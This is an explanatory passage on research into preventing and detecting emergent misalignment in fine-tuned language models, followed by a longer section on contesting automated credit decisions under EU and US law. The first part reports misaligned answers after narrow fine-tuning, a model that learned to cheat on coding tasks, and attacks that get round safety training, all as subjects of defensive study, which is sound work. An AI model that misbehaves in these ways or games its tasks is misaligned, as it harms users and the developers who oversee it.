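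Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept instead. A person first picks out the directions that stand for unwanted concepts, much as in the SHIFT repair of the profession classifier. The program then removes these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, as in the repair that removed a watermark's direction from an image classifier. The model therefore has to learn to fit the examples without using those concepts. The developers switch the ablation off after fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues report about a tenth as many misaligned answers as with ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of performance on the training task. The method doesn't change the training data, but someone has to recognise the harmful concepts in advance.

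*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared persona vectors with several methods that do not look inside the model, but not with concept ablation. One of these methods penalises answers that differ from the original model's. Another, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, so that the bad examples can be learned as following an instruction. The remaining methods mix in harmless examples. The researchers also checked whether the model could still learn the narrow task in the training data, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to teach it something unusual.

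| Method | Prevents broad misbehaviour | Learns harmless tasks | Learns the narrow task | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for change | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Persona vector | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random harmless examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selected harmless examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persona vectors worked very well when the model learned from written examples. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own answers, adding the evil vector could stop it from learning the task at all. Inoculation prompting worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters than on one with 32 billion.

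The best method overall chose examples that a misaligned model finds much less likely than an aligned one does. For each example, the program calculates

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε)

The loss measures how improbable the answer is under a model, and ε is a small constant that stops examples with a very low aligned loss from dominating. If the misaligned models have an average loss of 1.5 and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. The method requires some misaligned models for comparison, but it doesn't involve interpreting their activations.

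Other changes to the data may work even better. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences mixed with a model's reports about itself. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples or using inoculation prompting. It also requires more training data. If the reports make up a third of the dataset, they increase its size by half, while inoculation prompting adds no examples.

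Interpretability could help correct training data if features revealed which documents cause a fault. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind misbehaviour, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. When a language model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, fine-tuning on it did cause misalignment, in up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers, compared with 4.0% when the material came from random pages. This suggests that both the topic and the form of the text matter. Nobody has shown that deleting the pages from the original training data would prevent the fault, as Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources for that experiment.

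### Starting safety training from chosen directions

SAE features can also guide ordinary safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning method LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a layer's weights, and B determines the directions in which the layer's output can change. Training normally has to find useful directions from scratch. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead initialise B with directions from the SAE features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe answers, a method they call SAILS.

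For harmful requests, the table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged safe. The last column is for the versions the models' makers released after much more extensive training.

| Model | Safety prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | SAILS | Maker's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.0 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
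| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 99.2 | 97.8 |

SAILS improved safety more than prompting and both kinds of fine-tuning on every model. It also scored slightly higher than LoRA on tests of general ability (for example, 0.404 against 0.350 on the larger Gemma). On that model, attacks designed to get round safety training succeeded 13.1% of the time with SAILS, compared with 20.3% with LoRA.

The chosen directions worked best when used only as a starting point for training. Adding a penalty for moving away from them lowered the smaller Gemma model's safety rate from 96.8% to 95.2%. Without the penalty, though, training can move the correction away from the directions people can read, so the finished correction is less interpretable than its starting point.

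It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that their method can recover all the relevant directions while a method using raw activations cannot, but they allow the raw method only one direction. A fairer comparison would let it use several. The ability tests consist of questions about science, common sense and reading, and would not show whether the model had started to refuse harmless requests, a side effect that matters for the third test.

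### Rechecking a deployed model

After any of these corrections, developers have to repeat the four tests on the system that people use, including its instructions and filters. To check that the correction fixes the case, they need to run the original prompt many times, because a language model's answers vary. If a fault used to appear in 10% of answers, 30 good answers in a row would happen about 4% of the time without any repair.

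Tests on related cases need varied questions more than repeated ones. Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment with 30 answers to each of eight questions, so the 1.3% for the repaired Gemma model means three bad answers out of 240. A low rate on eight questions is weak evidence of how the model behaves on the thousands of other subjects where it might misbehave. When OpenAI's team tested their retrained model on a broader set of misbehaviours, all of them had decreased, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

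To find side effects, developers can give the old and new versions the same questions and count improvements and new mistakes separately. If a correction fixes 40 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 35, accuracy rises by only half a percentage point, which hides the 35 mistakes that the old version did not make.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* reports that a model trained with inoculation prompting can still misbehave when its instructions resemble the inoculation prompt. A recheck that uses only the standard instructions would miss this misbehaviour. Adding the self-reports to inoculation prompting reduced it.

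Internal features can give developers an early warning of misalignment when they retrain a model. At OpenAI, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the standard misalignment test still gave a score of zero. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also scored zero. But if developers repair a model by suppressing a feature, a low reading for that feature afterwards is no evidence that the repair worked. Longer retraining may also change the model so much that the old SAE no longer describes it well.

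Developers who edit facts directly can also check the weights. A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix to a single layer, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that changed. A company could use this method to check a deployed model for unrecorded edits.

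## Contesting an automated decision

Someone who has just been refused a bank loan usually has only a letter to go on, while developers repairing a model have its parameters, its data and time to experiment. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes an explanation might serve.

- Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. Its developers and the institution using it have to answer that question, with evidence about everyone it affects. A safety case is an argument of this kind.
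- Recourse is advice about one person's next application, and it takes the present decision as correct.
- Contestability concerns one person's past decision. Huang and Grote define it as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked.

A model can be well justified and still wrong about a particular applicant. If it is 95% accurate, the applicant has to show that they are probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

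People seeking recourse also need different information from people contesting a decision. "One more internship would have got you an interview" is useful for recourse because an applicant can do another internship. An applicant can't act on "You would have got an interview if you were white" as advice, but it is a strong reason to complain. Recourse also relies on the assumption that both sides want the same thing, but an employer may prefer that a rejected applicant never finds the mistake.

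A person needs more information to get an automated decision overturned than to get it reviewed. For a review, Huang and Grote require only enough to show a serious possibility of error.

### How to compute a counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input would have to differ for the decision to change, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if your income were €5,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the standard method in 2017. A program searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

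λ · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f is the model's score and t is the score the person needs. The first term penalises altered inputs that miss the target, and d penalises those that differ a lot from the person's data. The program repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to t. To measure the difference, it adds up the changes to all the input variables:

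d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. If it is €10,000 for income and four years for time in a job, then an extra €5,000 counts as 0.5 and an extra year as 0.25. Adding up absolute differences favours answers that change only a few variables, and these answers are easier to read.

A program can generate counterfactual explanations from only the model's outputs, or at most its gradients, so the bank can keep the model secret. Wachter and colleagues expected these explanations to help people contest decisions and plan for the next one, because they reveal which facts mattered. Selbst and Barocas added in 2018 that people can compare an explanation with their own sense of what is reasonable.

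In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give an example from a public dataset of German loans. Their model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. They argue that this inconsistency is not enough to overturn the refusal, although the applicant seems to have a good complaint, since asking for more money should not make someone more creditworthy.

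### What makes a decision wrong

Their argument depends on two meanings of "wrong". A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It therefore estimates the probability of repayment and approves a loan if the estimate is above a threshold τ. Three decisions can then differ:

- The normatively correct decision is to approve exactly those people who would in fact repay.
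- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ, where x is the person's true data and p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with those data.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the data the bank has recorded and p̂ is its model's estimate.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse applicants whose probability of repaying is below 0.70, and 100 applicants each have a true probability of 0.66. Under this policy, the bank refuses all of them, so none of the refusals is epistemically contestable. But about 66 of the applicants would have repaid, so their refusals are normatively contestable.

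Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people whose data are similar to the applicant's:

| Level | Meaning | Evidence they link to it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank is wrong about this person | New evidence that overrules the old |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true data do not support the decision | Wrong data, or disagreement between equally good models |
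| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar case | Counterfactuals or Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar case | LIME |

All of these standards come from the bank's own goals and threshold. This helps applicants, because most disputes never reach a court and a bank can hardly reject its own standards. But relying on these standards leaves out complaints about the standards themselves, such as a threshold that is too strict or past discrimination in the data.

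### An error nearby

An explanation might reveal an error in a model without showing that the contested decision is wrong, as in this artificial case adapted from the paper. Each applicant has one measured value, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold is 0.5. A faulty model gives a score of 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest.

| x | True probability | Model's score | Model's decision | Decision the data support |
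|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that the model would have approved someone at 0.26. The two are so similar that the bank should treat them alike. The model has therefore made a mistake, but it should have rejected both applicants rather than approved both.

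LIME, the attribution method from the wolf example, fits a simple linear formula to the model's scores around one case. Around 0.60, the formula would show the score falling as x rises, although the true probability rises. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some of the scores must be wrong. But every decision in that area is still right, because the scores and the true probabilities are all above 0.5.

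Anchors, a method from 2018, looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision, such as refusing applicants with "a low current account balance and a loan of more than 31 months". A refused applicant may believe that other facts, such as large savings, are sufficient grounds for approval. If the applicant is right, and enough similar cases satisfy both sets of conditions, the model must have wrongly refused some of them.

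The argument is weaker for Anchors than for the other two methods. If large savings are sufficient grounds for a loan and the applicant has them, then the refusal is wrong. In the paper's counterexample, the decision is right only because the rule about sufficient grounds does not cover the person. Even in the loan case, the rule is what proves the refusal wrong, and the applicant could have cited it without an explanation from Anchors.

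An error on a nearby case can also be good reason to review a decision, even if it does not prove that the decision is wrong. The model that preferred a larger loan was a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues had deliberately allowed to overfit. It was 68% accurate, which is worse than the accuracy of about 70% it would have had by calling every applicant creditworthy. The odd explanation was a symptom of a bad model, and a bank that investigated the complaint would have discovered the problem. The counterfactual would therefore have met Huang and Grote's lower standard.

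### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.70 gives an applicant a score of 0.66 and refuses the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a different decision.

The simplest ground for contesting a decision is wrong data. The applicant finds that the bank recorded an income of €24,000 instead of €42,000. With the correct income, the same model gives a score of 0.74, which is above the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal is then epistemically contestable if the model makes the right decision when it has the right data. The bank can hardly dispute this assumption while using the model to decide on loans. The applicant has to learn what data the bank has on file, prove the true income and find out what the model does with it. For the last step, Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people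 run the model on a limited number of inputs of their choice.

A counterfactual might also reveal this error. If the letter stated that an income of €35,000 would have been enough, the applicant would see that something was wrong. But the letter might instead mention the length of the loan, which would not reveal the error. Huang and Grote make the same point with an applicant whose bank miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

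Now suppose that the recorded income was right, but two other models, just as accurate as the bank's, give the applicant 0.72 and 0.75. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. It arises because developers make many choices that the data do not determine, including the random starting values for training. If the bank has no reason to prefer its own model, the refusal depends partly on chance.

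Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on error:

P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about this person) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Here one model in three refuses, so a third of the models are wrong if approval is right, and two thirds are wrong if refusal is right. The calculation assumes that the data are correct, so the applicant should check them first. The comparison models should also be a random sample, chosen without looking at this applicant's data. Otherwise either side could keep training models until one gave the answer it wanted.

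This limit also holds if the bank's model is right and the other two are wrong, so it does not mean that the bank's refusal has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Disagreement shows that the decision is fragile, but it does not show which decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues set no level of disagreement at which the bank should reverse its decision, and few people would insist on a reversal if 95 out of 100 models supported refusal. Disagreement therefore seems a better reason for a review than for automatic approval. The bank could also average the three scores, which here gives 0.71, just enough for a loan.

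The last kind is evidence that the model does not use. The applicant may have signed a permanent employment contract last week, or a student accused of cheating may have dated drafts of the essay. Without this information, even a perfect model can be wrong about the person. The bank usually has no model that includes the new fact, so it cannot calculate a new score to compare with the threshold. The applicant has to persuade a member of staff that the contract makes enough difference to change the decision.

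Freiesleben and colleagues support this with the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for others. Take 200 applicants, each with a probability of repayment of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.70, the bank approves them all, and 50 do not repay. New evidence then divides them into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.69 and 0.81:

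| | Refused but would repay | Approved but do not repay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new evidence | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| With the new evidence | 69 | 19 | 88 |

The principle still holds if the bank counts costs instead of mistakes. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense if a bad loan costs the bank 7 units for every 3 it loses by refusing a good customer. With those costs, the total falls from 350 to 340. This helps the bank, but not the 69 people it refuses who would have repaid. The principle also depends on collecting evidence whether it helps or hurts the applicant. Applicants will submit a new contract but not a warning from their employer, and the reviewer has to allow for that.

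### Several questions instead of one answer

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals on cases of discrimination, people to whom a model's patterns do not apply, and errors in the data. They start with the real case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. Unless this is true, he has no case against the test, and even then he also has to show that his illness caused the poor result and had little to do with the job.

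In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which assumption to challenge. His diagnosis, which the model left out, is new evidence that overrides the evidence behind the prediction.

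Most of the difficulties arise because one decision always has many true counterfactuals. A rejected applicant might have succeeded with a doctorate, more experience or a different skin colour. An employer who chooses which of these to mention can pick the most harmless. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant may rely on the counterfactual about skin colour even if the program ranks another as a smaller change.

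Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are 7 combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

They therefore propose that people ask the model several questions of their own choosing. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about race, without waiting for the employer to volunteer either answer. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. A case worker who knows the law, the subject and earlier complaints would help people use their questions well. Huang and Grote accept that this would be expensive and that better-informed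 people might learn to game the system.

The proposal would stop employers from choosing the explanation, but a reassuring answer would prove little. If the model has no input for race, nobody can change that input and compare the results, even though postcode may have much the same effect as race. People questioning the model also cannot discover that it ignores thalassaemia unless someone thinks to ask about it.

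Neither paper reports a trial with people contesting real decisions. Their arguments show what different kinds of evidence could establish, but not whether people who receive an explanation get more wrong decisions reversed.

### What the law gives people now

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the person consents or the law authorises them. If the decision rests on a contract or consent,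 the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, part of its introductory text. Recitals guide courts but do not create rights by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough.

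The Court added that it might be enough to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider inadequate for contesting a decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

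Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR could support more than this. The right to give one's point of view fits their proposal that people may submit new evidence. They also argue that an explanation could include access to the model and a report on how much equally good models disagree. Recital 71, under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors, supports their case. But while Article 15 firmly establishes access to one's own data, the right to learn about other equally good models is so far only an interpretation.

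The EU AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a decision is only partly automated. Under Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, people can ask whoever uses a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not provide for a review or reversal of the decision.

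The Act's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, as amended in July 2026, sets a general application date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions, so it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying most of these systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 before then. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

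In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets them see the credit report that the lender relied on and dispute mistakes in it, which the credit agency generally has to investigate within 30 days. These rights would help the applicant with the misrecorded income, but not one whose data are correct and whose result depends on which of several equally good models the bank happened to choose.

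### What experts wanted from explanations

State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decision. Some scored each input's contribution, and others described a similar applicant with a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking information. The researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people use their rights, and they worried that the bank and the applicant have different interests.

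For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, chosen for backgrounds such as work with EU institutions, legislatures or standards bodies. The experts discussed an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to look for fraud, and imagined how someone it had flagged might respond. Besides a description of how the algorithm works, several wanted reasons why the agency was entitled to use it in this way, and one mentioned knowing who was in charge and whom to contact. Another said that a description does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

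The experts also wanted ways to complain outside the courts, such as mediation or an ombudsman, since some people cannot exercise their rights without help. They expected explanations to achieve little if an agency had designed a system to punish people or aimed it mainly at vulnerable groups. Some worried that agencies offering good explanations would receive more complaints than they could handle.

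Both studies are small, and the participants were specialists rather than people who had lost a loan or a benefit. The studies help identify what is missing from current explanations, but they do not show that supplying it would lead to more successful complaints.

### From an upheld complaint to a corrected model

An organisation can uphold a complaint without changing its model. The bank corrects the income, runs the application again and approves the loan, and the next applicant with a mistyped income gets the same treatment as before. What the bank should do for other people depends on what the complaint revealed:

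| What the complaint shows | Remedy for the applicant | Remedy for others |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Correct the record and run the model again | Find out how the error arose and check other records from the same source |
| Equally good models disagree | Have a person review the case | Compare several models routinely and refer disagreements to staff |
| The model ignores an important fact | Weigh the new evidence | Collect that fact from everyone and test a model that uses it |
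| The decision depends on race | Reverse the decision | Remove the dependence and test the repaired model on new cases |

Only the last two normally require a new model. Developers can use the methods for repairing classifiers, but only if they hear about the complaint, and the staff who handle appeals may have no reason to tell them. Schmude and colleagues note that much of today's AI is static and does not update its decisions in response to the people they affect. In the Austrian case, a phone company refused the contract and a credit agency produced the credit assessment. The phone company could make an exception for a customer, but it could not retrain the agency's model.

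A single complaint is also weak evidence about a model. If developers add one corrected case to 100,000 training examples, the model will hardly change. Forty upheld complaints from self-employed applicants would be much stronger evidence, because they suggest that the model does badly on this slice. The developers could then collect other applications from self-employed people and measure the model's error rate on them, as they would for a slice that a program had found.

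The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study doubted that individual complaints would change much, because people mostly want to resolve their own case. An agency that settles each complaint separately may never have to look for a pattern in its decisions. The experts saw more promise in collective action, such as class actions against a pattern of decisions, but thought this had not been explored enough in EU law.

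Retraining on complaints also risks bias, because almost all complaints come from people the bank refused, and people who were wrongly approved don't contest the decision. A model retrained only on upheld complaints would therefore approve steadily more applicants, whether or not it had been refusing too many. The bank can reduce this bias by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested decisions, including approvals. It should also record whether people who won their appeals repay their loans, because it normally doesn't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.
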